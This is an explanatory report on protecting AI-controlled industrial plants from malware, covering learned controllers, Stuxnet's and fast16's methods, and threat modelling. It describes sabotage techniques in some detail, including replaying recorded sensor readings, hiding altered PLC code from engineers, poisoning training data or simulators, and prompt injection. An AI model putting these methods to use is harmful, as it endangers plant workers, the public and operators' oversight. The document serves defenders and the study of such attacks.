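# Securing AI-based industrial control systems against malware

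## How AI controls industrial plants

An industrial control system consists of the computers, networks and devices that measure and control a physical process, such as distilling a solvent, treating drinking water or burning cement. It is a type of operational technology (OT), the computing that monitors or changes physical equipment. Most control systems run on logic that engineers wrote by hand. Since the late 1970s, however, some plants have handed part of the control to software that copies the rules of skilled operators and, more recently, to models that engineers fit to plant data or train in simulation.

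In offices, malware (software written to do harm) mostly steals data or locks it up for ransom. In an industrial plant, it can also overfill a tank or destroy a compressor. When AI controls the plant, malware has additional targets, including the model file and the data the model relies on. Protecting such a plant starts with knowing its parts and what passes between them.

### One control cycle

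In a hypothetical example, a 10 m³ tank normally contains 6 m³ of liquid, and liquid leaves it at 0.2 m³ per minute. A learned controller sets the inflow anywhere between 0 and 0.6 m³ per minute. Engineers fitted this controller's behaviour to data or simulation instead of writing it by hand.

Each cycle begins when a sensor measures the tank level and sends the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives equipment in a fixed cycle. The PLC passes the reading to the learned controller, which returns a set point, a target for the PLC to hold. If the tank holds slightly less than 6 m³, the set point might be an inflow of 0.25 m³ per minute. The PLC compares this target with the measured flow, opens the inlet valve a little and starts again. The 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, describes such arrangements as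 nested loops, in which one loop supplies the set point for another and cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. AI controllers usually work in the slower, outer loop.

Several other machines are connected to this loop. Operators monitor the process and can change set points through a screen called the human-machine interface. A data historian archives the readings and commands, and engineers training a model often use that archive. Engineers program and configure the controllers from a computer called the engineering workstation, so an intruder who takes it over may be able to rewrite the PLC's program.

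Hazardous processes also have a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves and brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. In the example tank, an independent high-level switch does this by shutting off the inflow at 9 m³. With the inlet fully open, the tank gains 0.4 m³ per minute, so the liquid rises from its normal level to the switch in 7.5 minutes and would reach the brim after 10 minutes. Designers used to keep safety systems physically separate from everything else. NIST notes that some modern products let the safety and control systems communicate, or put both in one device. This gives operators more information from the safety system, but may also give malware a path into it.

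### Where AI sits in the plant

Engineers commonly sort these machines by the Purdue model, whose levels run from the equipment up to the business network. In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, and seven partner agencies published guidance that maps uses of AI onto these levels.

| Purdue level | What belongs there | AI at this level |
|---|---|---|
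| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps | Source of the data that trains models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models in some devices, for spotting anomalies, balancing loads or keeping a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and the supervisory systems of one line or process | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
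| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production management | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company systems | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse exported plant data |

Most of these uses are monitoring or advice. Learned controllers that steer the process directly often connect to a distributed control system, the network of controllers and supervisory computers that runs a single site. The agencies put such systems at Level 2, so an attacker who compromises a model there is one step from the PLCs. From a compromised language model on the business network, the attacker would have to get through more levels, provided that the connections between them are few and guarded.

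### Four kinds of AI controller

Expert systems are the oldest kind. They act on rules written down from the knowledge of human operators, and cement kilns were an early use because kilns resist exact calculation. Conditions in the burning zone are hard to measure, and laboratory results on the product arrive late. A paper by an engineer at the Danish kiln builder F.L. Smidth, UNIDO's *Kiln Control* (1980), shows how "fuzzy" rules get round the problem. The simplified controller in the paper uses two quantities. One is free lime, the share of lime left uncombined in the product, which is high when the kiln has burned too cool. The other is the torque on the kiln's drive, which tends to fall as the burning zone cools. Three states of each give nine rules for changing the fuel, in litres per hour:

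| | Torque rising | Torque steady | Torque falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free lime high | 0 | +150 | +300 |
| Free lime acceptable | −150 | 0 | +150 |
| Free lime low | −300 | −150 | 0 |

A fuzzy controller grades from 0 to 1 how well the current situation fits each description, so it does not have to choose one cell. In the paper's worked case, free lime is 1.1 per cent, which counts as "high" to degree 0.85 and "acceptable" to degree 0.07, while the torque is "steady" to degree 0.75 and "falling" to degree 0.08. The controller weights each rule by the lower of its two grades, so the rule for high lime and steady torque contributes 0.75 × 150, or about 113 litres per hour. High lime with falling torque adds 24 and acceptable lime with falling torque adds 11, for a total correction of 148. According to the paper, the computer was no better than an experienced operator, but it took over much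 of the dull routine.

*Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process* (Järvensivu, Saari and Jämsä-Jounela, 2001) dates the first trials of fuzzy control at a cement plant to 1978 and the first rule-based expert system for kilns to 1982. By 1992, one such product, LINKman, was running in 42 plants, according to *ABB‐LINKMAN CLASSIC CONTROLS CEMENT KILN LIKE AN EXPERT* (Haspel, 1992). Järvensivu and colleagues' own system, at a Finnish pulp mill, combined fuzzy rules with neural networks (models made of many simple fitted units) on an ordinary Windows workstation. It adjusted the fan speed, the fuel feed and the kiln's rotation, and it checked every new set point against an allowed range before passing it on, a simple form of what is now called a safety limiter.

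Predictive control, the next kind, works from a forecast. A model estimates how the process will respond to various sequences of moves, an optimiser picks the sequence with the best forecast, and the controller carries out only the first move before it measures and plans again. For the example tank the model is a single line:

content in one minute = content now + inflow − outflow

Suppose the controller tries to return the tank to 6 m³ within five minutes and recalculates every minute. At 5 m³, the tank must gain 0.2 m³ per minute while losing another 0.2 through the outflow, so the controller sets the inflow to 0.4. Engineers can't write such a simple model for a real column or kiln, so they fit one to recorded data. The fitted numbers then matter as much as the program. If someone changes the outflow in the model from 0.2 to 0.3, the same program with the same target settles at 6.5 m³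 instead of 6, because that is the only level at which the planned inflow equals the true outflow. Commercial controllers usually estimate and cancel such steady errors, which would hide a small change to the model, but some changes could still be harmful.

Suppliers of industrial control systems use the term "AI" inconsistently. A trade article, World Cement's *Bringing the best of both*, argues that much of what newer suppliers sell to cement plants as AI is predictive control combined with estimates of quantities that no instrument measures. It also traces self-learning predictive control of a kiln back to 2001. A fitted model needs protection whether or not its supplier calls it AI.

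Reinforcement learning does not use a forecast at run time. During training, an algorithm tries actions in a simulator and receives a score, called the reward, after each one. It gradually adjusts a policy, which is a function from readings to actions, to maximise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are successive rewards and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the tank, the reward could be lower the further the volume is from 6 m³, and lower after each large movement of the valve. After training, the policy turns readings into commands, but it contains no rule or forecast that an operator could read.

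This makes the reward and the simulator decisive. The Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed one such algorithm with the Japanese automation company Yokogawa. In a Yokogawa release (2023), the institute's Takamitsu Matsubara calls the design of the reward the key to the method. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the engineers on that project built the simulator from real plant data, trained the controller in it, and reviewed the controller's actions before letting it control the column.

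Language-model agents are the newest kind of AI controller. A large language model produces text in response to text, and an agent is software that turns that output into actions. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) tested such agents on two tasks. In the first, the agent had to find a valid route from a fault back to normal operation on 180 randomly generated maps of plant states. Two OpenAI models from 2024 succeeded every time within five corrections. In the second, the agent set the power of two heaters on a laboratory rig and held the temperature about as well as a PID controller, which uses the standard feedback formula in industry.

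A year later, the same research group recommended a narrower role for the language model. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) leave low-level control with conventional controllers and let the model only propose what to do after a fault. The model's prompt contains the plant's state, the detected fault and relevant engineering documents. A separate validator checks each proposed action against the plant's rules or runs it in a simulation. If the validator rejects a proposal, it returns it to the model with the reason. After the permitted number of failed attempts, an engineered fallback takes over.

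They object to direct control because the output varies from run to run and may name equipment that does not exist or ignore the limits of a valve. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) likewise calls direct deployment in safety-critical settings unacceptable. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but speed is a separate obstacle. Vyas and colleagues consider cloud models comfortably fast enough only where a decision can take tens of seconds. Commercial products have so far been even less involved in direct control. For example, Emerson (2026), a large automation supplier, announced agents on 1 December that help engineers with process simulation and refinery planning.

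### Closed-loop and advisory use

How much harm a manipulated controller can do depends heavily on whether a person stands between it and the equipment. Closed-loop AI changes the process itself. Advisory AI recommends, and a person acts. (Vendors often call the advisory arrangement "open loop", a term that NIST reserves for equipment running on fixed settings.)

The best-known case of closed-loop AI control is a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan. Existing control systems could not handle the column, so experienced staff had been setting its valves by hand. For 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning controller set the valves instead. After a maintenance shutdown, the test resumed with the same model, although the plant had been modified in the meantime. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after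 almost a year of operation. Yokogawa reports that the controller cut steam use and CO₂ emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control. This figure covers only the steam previously used to hold the liquid level, not the whole plant's consumption.

The oil company Aramco has gone from one controller to several at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that multiple coordinated reinforcement-learning agents were running the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas with a solvent called amine. The company trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep using its safety functions. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the interlocks, the fixed logic that blocks dangerous combinations of actions, stayed intact. Yokogawa initially reported reductions of 10 to 15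 per cent in amine and steam use and around 5 per cent in power use, and a detailed evaluation is still under way.

Other closed-loop projects are less well established. A vendor's article in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes refinery agents that issue new set points every few minutes. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports that the petrochemical company Borouge completed a proof of concept for autonomous operation in a live plant at Ruwais in the United Arab Emirates, but the announcement gives only potential efficiency gains, of up to 20 per cent.

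The German chemical company Evonik uses AI to advise plant operators. According to the trade journal Chemical Processing, its subsidiary Evonik Oxeno said in November 2026 that it had put AI-based process models into live operation at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. The models combine machine learning with equations for heat and reactions, and draw on more than a million precomputed simulations. Within seconds, they suggest operating conditions, which operators review before changing anything. In late 2024, operators of one distillation process received a dashboard built on the models. Evonik's researchers found that daily steam use in that process then fell by 6 per cent on average.

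Evonik and Imubit (2026) are testing advisory models in Singapore that estimate a catalyst's remaining life. At the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, an advisory assistant from the automation company Honeywell has forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarms, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*.

The companies that sell or use these systems supplied all of these performance figures, which cover energy, stability and product quality. Neither of Yokogawa's releases reports a test with falsified readings or a tampered model. The year of smooth operation at ENEOS is therefore good evidence that the controller works in both winter and summer, but it provides very little evidence of how the controller would perform if an intruder interfered with it.

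An advisory system may not stay advisory. Evonik is developing an automatic transfer of the models' results to its plant control systems, and Imubit describes its products as progressing from advice to automation. A security assessment made while operators reviewed each recommendation would be out of date once the transfer became automatic. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that influences control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Advisory systems are safer only as long as operators have some independent way to judge the advice.

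### What malware can change

The agencies warn that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, models and software to produce wrong outcomes or to get past safety measures. Together with the ordinary parts of a control system, these make seven things to protect. The example tank shows what changing each one could do.

| Target | Possible effect on the example tank |
|---|---|
| Code in the PLC or in the software that runs the AI | The PLC no longer closes the inlet when the learned controller calls for less inflow |
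| Model | With a false outflow of 0.3 m³ per minute in its model, a simple predictive controller settles at 6.5 m³ |
| Rules | In a rule-based version, "close the inlet above 7 m³" becomes "above 9.5 m³", which is higher than the safety switch |
| Training data | Altered records make high levels look normal, and the next version of the controller allows them |
| Readings | The sensor value arrives 1 m³ too low, so the controller holds 7 m³ and registers 6 |
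| Commands | An inflow command of 0.2 m³ per minute becomes 0.6 on its way to the valve |
| Displays | The operator's screen shows a steady 6 m³ while the tank fills |

Malware can combine several kinds of tampering. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and was discovered in 2010, changed the code in programmable logic controllers while operators saw normal readings. The AI model, the rules and the training data deserve particular attention because malware can change them without altering any program in the plant, so a check that looks only for altered code would miss the change.

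A brief search of news and research in December 2026 found no documented case of malware attacking an AI controller itself. This is weak reassurance, because few plants run such controllers in closed loop, so attackers have had few targets, and because an investigator would need a trusted copy of the model to tell tampering from ordinary error. Some recent reports mention both AI and control systems but concern other threats. For example, the US advisory covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) is about attackers who use AI against conventional PLCs.

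*What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes two relevant cases, although neither involved an AI controller. In one, an intruder at an Israeli food producer switched refrigeration valves to manual and fixed them open, and liquid CO₂ destroyed the compressors. An attacker who can do that has bypassed the automatic controller, so it makes no difference whether the controller was a neural network or hand-written logic.

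The other case is fast16, a sabotage program with core components from 2005. It spread through Windows networks and corrupted the results of engineering simulations, including calculations relevant to nuclear weapons, without alerting the engineers. It did not interfere with machinery. But Yokogawa trained its controllers for ENEOS and Fadhili on simulators, and a corrupted simulator could teach a controller the wrong behaviour before anyone installed it in a plant.

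## What Stuxnet did and what it teaches

Stuxnet targeted one site, the Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant's centrifuges contain tall tubes, called rotors, that spin uranium gas at about 63,000 revolutions per minute to enrich it for nuclear fuel or weapons. Each cascade consists of 164 centrifuges piped together in 15 stages. Conventional Siemens PLCs ran the cascades, with no AI involved. The case still matters for AI-controlled plants because analysts have traced in unusual detail how the malware got from an ordinary Windows computer to the valves.

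The security company Symantec first published its main analysis, the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, on 30 September 2010. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, later described an older version that was circulating by November 2007. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the control-system specialist Ralph Langner, used the code and footage of the plant to work out what each version did to the centrifuges. Langner treats Stuxnet as an American operation and notes that officials described it to the *New York Times* in 2012.

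### Reaching computers without an internet connection

Engineers program Siemens PLCs from Windows computers that often have no internet connection. Stuxnet 0.5 reached these computers through project files for Step 7, the Siemens engineering software. Opening an infected project infected the computer, and engineers routinely share project files on USB sticks or by email.

The versions of 2009 and 2010, known as 1.x, spread more aggressively. The 2010 versions could infect a computer as soon as someone viewed the contents of a USB stick. On local networks, the 1.x versions spread by several routes, including a flaw in the Windows print service and a password that Siemens had built into its monitoring software. By Symantec's count, Stuxnet exploited four Microsoft vulnerabilities that had no patch at the time. Infected computers also passed newer versions to one another, so an update could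 reach machines that the attackers could not contact. The worm carried everything it needed for the sabotage, so it kept running when Iran blocked connections to the attackers' servers in August 2010.

Contractors probably carried Stuxnet into Natanz. According to the security company Kaspersky, the most widespread variant dates from 1 March 2010, and its first infection was on 23 March at Behpajooh, an industrial automation company in Isfahan. Threatpost's *Stuxnet's First Five Victims Provided Path to Natanz* reports that attackers hit Behpajooh once in 2009 and twice in 2010. How Stuxnet then got into Natanz is less certain, and Symantec calls its own account speculation. But Langner's argument that contractors carried it in is persuasive, because they had weaker security than the plant and regularly connected their laptops to its most critical systems.

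By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. The count covers only machines that could contact the attackers' servers, so it leaves out the isolated computers that mattered most. Langner thinks the worm spread beyond Natanz through contractors, who took it to their other clients, and through remote connections between companies. He rejects the popular story that it escaped when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected PLC, because an infected PLC contained only the sabotage code and nothing that could infect a laptop.

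### Recognising the target

Stuxnet spread widely but interfered with very few PLCs. Version 0.5 identified Natanz by the names engineers had given their equipment. In Symantec's example, the label PV-A21-8-160 means a valve on centrifuge 160 in cascade 8 of module A21. The malware accepted only module names from A21 to A28, with at most 18 cascades per module and 15 stages per cascade. It expected each cascade to have 163 or 164 centrifuge valves. It then scored the cascades by how well they fit this pattern and selected the best six.

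The 1.x versions instead checked the hardware, and went ahead only if they found a particular Siemens PLC whose configuration contained at least 33 instances of two identifying values. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, explain that the malware was searching for frequency converters, which set a motor's speed, from one Iranian and one Finnish manufacturer. One attack sequence also contained a normal motor frequency of 1,064 Hz, the same figure a government official had given their institute in 2008 for Iran's centrifuges.

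### Changing the controllers and hiding the change

The engineering software communicates with a PLC through a library, a file of shared functions. Stuxnet replaced this library with its own version. Stuxnet 1.x passed 93 of the original 109 functions through unchanged and intercepted the other 16, including those that read, write and list the blocks of a PLC's program.

This gave the malware control over both the program and the engineer's view of it. Stuxnet placed its own code at the start of the PLC's main program, so the code ran first in every cycle. If an engineer read the program back, the library removed the extra code from the copy shown on screen. If the engineer wrote a new version, the library infected it on the way to the PLC.

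Stuxnet hid its changes to the PLC only on infected computers. Symantec notes that an engineer using a clean computer could have recognised the altered blocks. Disconnecting the infected computer did not stop the malicious code, which kept running on the PLC.

### The overpressure attack and the rotor-speed attack

Stuxnet contained two separate attacks. The earlier one, in version 0.5, attacked the plant through its protection system. Iran's centrifuges broke so often that each had three valves to isolate it from the cascade when it began to vibrate. If several centrifuges in one stage were isolated, the pressure in the others rose, and an exhaust valve released the excess gas.

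McDonald and colleagues reconstruct the attack on this system as follows:

1. The malware waited until the cascades had been running steadily, which could take about 30 days.
2. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings.
3. It replayed the recording in a loop and closed the valves on most of the centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* puts the number at 110 of the 164 in a cascade.
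4. It left the valves open in the stage where gas entered, so gas flowed in but could not get out, and the pressure rose.
5. After about two hours at most, or earlier if the pressure exceeded five times its expected value, it opened most of the stage valves, blocked any changes for seven minutes and reset itself.

Langner thinks the malware also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the exhaust valves stayed closed however high the pressure rose. The plant's own program kept running, but it received false readings and its commands had no effect.

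The same method would work on the example tank. Malware could replay 21 seconds of readings around 6 m³ while it opened the inlet fully. The PLC, the learned controller and the operator's screen would all show a normal level. Only the independent high-level switch could stop the inflow. But at Natanz, Stuxnet targeted the protection system itself, and the Triton malware later targeted safety controllers.

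The rotor-speed attack, in the 1.x versions, used different PLCs. After about 13 days of observation, it set the centrifuges' target speed to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it lowered the target to 120 and then raised it again, which took 50 minutes. Excess speed strains a rotor, and so does passing through the speeds at which it vibrates. However, Albright and colleagues point out that 15 minutes may have been too short for the centrifuges to reach the top speed, and that they may have slowed by less than a fifth of the programmed amount.

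According to Langner, this second attack suspended the PLC's normal program, which then stopped updating the speed values in the PLC's memory. Any screen that took its values from there would have shown the old speed, which looked right because the speed was normally constant. Many accounts of Stuxnet say that this attack also replayed recorded readings, but Langner says it did not.

Langner considers the first attack much stealthier, partly because version 0.5 used no Windows vulnerabilities and looked like a legitimate or pirated Siemens project. Someone submitted a sample to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but antivirus companies identified it only six years later, using the newer versions as a guide. The Windows exploits and stolen certificates in the later versions stood out. The Belarusian company VirusBlokAda reported the worm in June 2010, a year after the earliest 1.x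 sample.

The first attack was also harder to notice in the plant, because alarms and control programs received plausible readings throughout. The second stopped legitimate code for up to an hour, which engineers could have found with ordinary diagnostic tools. Staff without ear protection might also have heard 164 rotors slowing down. But the first attack was tailored so precisely that a change in the number of centrifuges per cascade, which Iran later made, would have disabled it.

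### How much damage Stuxnet did

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The figure comes from Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a US think-tank, who used inspection reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The plant had 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one module, and the team concluded that it had replaced about 1,000 broken machines. Officials close to the IAEA told them that up to 10 per cent could fail in a normal year, or about 220 every three months, so losing 1,000 in a few months was well above normal.

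The cause of the centrifuge losses is less certain than the losses themselves. In 2010, the authors called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but also considered faulty parts or poor assembly. They could not confirm that the plant used the frequency converters that the malware looked for, although President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. By October 2011, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) stated without qualification that the malware had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges.

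Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, disputes this confidence. She calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the attack may even have benefited Iran. One reason is that it made the Iranians more careful about protecting their facilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to a Cato Institute article. This growth makes a lasting setback unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the loss of 1,000 centrifuges, because the stock might otherwise have grown faster.

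Langner estimates that Stuxnet caused a two-year delay and argues that the attackers wanted limited damage. In the summer of 2010, Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage, so destroying all the working ones at once would have gained the attackers little. A steady series of unexplained breakdowns could instead make the engineers doubt their own design. The limits built into both attacks fit this reading. But Langner concedes that no outsider knows how many PLCs Stuxnet infected, and it is also unknown whether version 0.5 succeeded.

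International inspectors were counting the machines, but outsiders still could not clearly tell failures caused by sabotage from those caused by poor quality. Sabotage is easier to hide in a plant where equipment often fails.

### fast16: wrong answers from engineering software

The program fast16, which corrupted engineering simulations, became publicly known only in April 2026, when Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne published an analysis of it.

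Symantec's *Fast16* identifies the targets as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two programs that simulate car crashes, explosions and other extreme loads. The malware changed the programs' instructions as Windows read them from disk, leaving the files themselves unaltered. It used 101 rules to find the right places to change in up to ten versions of the software.

If a simulation involved high explosives, fast16 then reduced the calculated pressure once the density of the simulated material exceeded 30 g/cm³, a level that uranium reaches only in an implosion. In one variant, the reduction grew gradually with density, until the program reported 1 per cent of the true pressure at 60 g/cm³. If the reduction was linear, the program would still report about 90 per cent of the true pressure at 33 g/cm³, an error that could pass for an ordinary modelling problem.

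fast16 copied itself to other machines on the same network but not beyond it. Kamluk and Guerrero-Saade, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), conclude that the attackers wanted "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility". Engineers often check a result they distrust by repeating the calculation on another computer, and a second computer in the facility would then have given the same wrong answer.

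Nobody has established how well this worked. Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies, because the malware changed some outputs but not the values that depend on them. The attackers also seem to have added rules for an older version of the software after those for a newer one, perhaps because a suspicious user had gone back to the old version.

The evidence about who was behind fast16 is also indirect. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that the name fast16 appears in leaked material from the US National Security Agency. In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) says that it is almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that it was used against Iran. Reversemode (2026) is more cautious, calling it plausible that Iran relied on LS-DYNA for this kind of work.

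The danger to training simulators is an inference, not a finding of any of these analysts, but the example tank shows how it could arise. Suppose malware changes the tank's simulator so that, above 8 m³, the level rises at only a tenth of the true rate. With the inlet fully open, the real tank goes from 8 to 9 m³ in 2.5 minutes. The simulated tank takes 25 minutes, so a controller trained there could learn to close the valve too late. Tests in the same simulator would make this look safe. Comparing the simulator with plant records would reveal the error only if the records included levels above 8 m³, which are rare in a well-run plant.

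### Which lessons apply to a learned controller

Stuxnet and fast16 both attacked conventional software, so applying their lessons to learned controllers takes some inference. Most of the lessons still apply, but one important check does not.

**Isolation has gaps.** Langner calls firewalls and air gaps (the absence of any network connection) useful but insufficient, because authorised people carry files and laptops across them. This applies at least as strongly to a learned controller, because engineers may take plant data out for training and bring a new model back in. Plant staff trust that model much as staff at Natanz trusted their project files. Dividing the network into zones reduces the number of routes, but someone still has to check what comes through the permitted ones.

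**A valid signature does not prove that a file is safe.** Some of Stuxnet's drivers carried digital signatures made with certificates stolen from two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. The first of these signatures dates from 25 January 2010, and the issuer revoked the Realtek certificate almost six months later, on 16 July. An attacker who obtains the key for signing AI models can likewise sign a harmful one. If someone tampers with the training data or the simulator instead, the developer will unknowingly sign the harmful model.

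**Displays can be wrong.** Stuxnet falsified the program shown to engineers and, in the overpressure attack, the process readings shown to operators. This matters more in closed-loop use, because the controller itself acts on the false readings. Inspecting the model would not reveal the attack, because the model would be working correctly on false inputs. Engineers need a measurement that reaches them by a separate path, or a way to check whether the readings are consistent with the physics of the process.

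**Precise sabotage takes knowledge of the process.** Symantec estimates that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers, and that they needed the plant's design documents and a copy of its control hardware. Langner argues that they must also have tested it on working centrifuges filled with uranium gas. The need for this knowledge and testing gives other plants only limited protection. Langner attributes more than half of the development cost to hiding the attack, which an attacker who does not mind discovery can avoid. Many power and chemical plants also use similar equipment, so knowledge of one helps an attacker with the next.

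A learned controller may make this research easier. An attacker who steals the training simulator can rehearse the attack on it, and the labelled plant data may describe the process better than the engineering drawings do. But it is hard to predict how a learned controller will respond to a small change in its model, so an attacker who wants a specific effect may find it simpler to change the PLC's code, as Stuxnet did.

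**Comparing the program with a trusted version only partly works.** At Natanz, an engineer with a clean computer could have read the PLC's program and seen code that didn't belong. An engineer can check an expert system's rules the same way. In the lime kiln controller's table of nine rules, for example, an engineer would notice a rule that cut the fuel when the kiln was too cool. But a learned controller consists of thousands or millions of fitted numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the controller will overfill a tank.

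Engineers can still compare the model file with a known-good copy, bit by bit, on a computer that the malware does not control. This finds any change made after the copy was stored, but it can't find tampering during training. It also stops working if the controller keeps learning in the plant, because the file then changes for legitimate reasons.

The remaining option is to test how the controller behaves. If it reads only the tank level, 1,001 tests cover the range from 0 to 10 m³ in steps of 0.01 m³. But if it has 20 inputs, testing every combination of just ten values for each would take 10²⁰ tests. Stuxnet and fast16 both stayed inactive until a narrow set of conditions occurred, and tests could easily miss a harmful response hidden in a model in the same way.

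## Decide which attacks to defend against

No plant can test its controller against every possible input or guard every file and device equally well, so its engineers have to decide which attacks to stop first. They record that decision in a threat model, which lists what could go wrong in the process, who could cause it, from where, and what should prevent it. Engineers who begin with the AI because it is new may overlook simpler attacks. Malware can make a tank overflow by changing the model or by sending an ordinary command to the valve, and an attacker will usually choose whichever is easier.

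### Work back from the physical harm

The example tank normally contains 6 m³ and has an independent switch that closes the inlet at 9 m³. Suppose a pump draws off the outflow. The tank could overflow, it could run empty and ruin the pump, or production could simply stop.

The next step is to find the commands or readings that would cause each of these outcomes. An overflow requires two failures at once. More liquid must flow in than out, and the switch must fail to close the inlet. A false command, a changed PLC program, a falsified reading or a tampered model could each cause the first failure. A falsified reading would have to be at least 3 m³ too low, so that the controller kept the volume at 9 m³ while the reading showed 6. But as long as the switch has its own sensor and valve, these changes can only trip the switch and interrupt production, not spill liquid.

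It takes only one failure to empty the tank. If the inlet stays closed, the 6 m³ drain away in 30 minutes, and a high-level switch can't prevent this. The tank needs a second switch that stops the pump when the level is low. Engineers who began with a list of attacks on AI models could easily have missed the need for it.

They then have to work out who could change each command, reading or file, and from which machine. The people include those with permission to make changes, such as a contractor who delivers new versions of the model, because malware on their computers can make the same changes. The machines include every device that can reach the PLCs, even if nobody thinks of it as a way in.

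An attacker got into a small heat and power plant in Poland through such a device. On 29 December 2025, the attacker stopped several Siemens PLCs and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people. None of them lost heat, because the operators quickly reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. The plant at first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance there.

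Engineers can draw up a threat model by working backward, as investigators do after an attack, from the equipment an attacker could stop to the ways of reaching it. Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, needed more than three months to trace a stopped turbine at a heating plant back to the attacker's point of entry. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that the attacker broke into a wind farm and from there entered a private mobile network, which the grid operator used to communicate with energy sites. A faulty configuration let any device on that network contact any other, including a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password and could reach the plant's control system. The attacker explored the plant for a week before stopping anything.

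### Check the list against ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains two public catalogues of attackers' methods, which help to find gaps in such a list. One of them, ATT&CK for ICS, covers industrial control systems. It groups methods by the attacker's goal, such as getting in, avoiding detection or interfering with the process, and links them to real cases. For instance, MITRE ATT&CK's *Unitronics Defacement Campaign* (2024) describes how the group CyberAv3ngers defaced the operator screens of PLCs in several industries in November 2023.

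The catalogue also gives defenders a common vocabulary. The appendix to NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) uses the ATT&CK entry "Masquerading" for malicious scripts disguised as monitoring tools. A plant's engineers can look up the entry and check whether they would notice such a script on their own network.

ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, including data poisoning, model tampering, inputs designed to mislead a model, and prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions. Most of its cases come from ordinary IT products such as email filters and chatbots, so engineers have to work out what the same methods would do to industrial equipment such as valves.

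A plant with a learned controller needs both ATT&CK and ATLAS, because a single attack can use techniques from both. An intruder might enter the historian with a stolen password (ATT&CK), alter the records that engineers use to train the next controller (ATLAS), and so cause that controller to send a wrong command to the inlet valve (ATT&CK). However, neither catalogue covers weaknesses specific to the plant, such as the tank's lack of a low-level switch, or how likely an attack is.

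### What attackers did in 2025 and 2026

Past attacks are the best guide to likelihood, although the public record is thin. Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026), in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. They included only deliberate attacks on public record and are certain that the count is too low. But they define physical effects broadly, including production delays after attacks that disabled only office computers and the grounding of a container ship because of GPS jamming. Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells the kind of hardware gateway that their report recommends.

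Peterson (2026) reports in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025* that 23 of the 57 attacks were ransomware, while hacktivists (politically motivated amateurs) carried out 11 and states carried out 3. Ginter and colleagues suspect that most of the other 20 were also ransomware. They write that state and hacktivist attacks together doubled, from 7 to 14. Peterson replies that state attacks alone halved, from 6 to 3, and that percentages aren't useful with numbers this small.

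Only some of these attackers got into control systems. In earlier years, attackers directly compromised OT in roughly 30 per cent of cases. The same share of the 57 attacks would be about 17 worldwide, but this is a guess because 65 per cent of the reports from 2025 are too vague to classify.

The count, published in March 2026, leaves out Poland as a near miss because power and heat kept flowing. Months later, CERT Polska disclosed the stopped turbine, which seems to meet the count's criteria.

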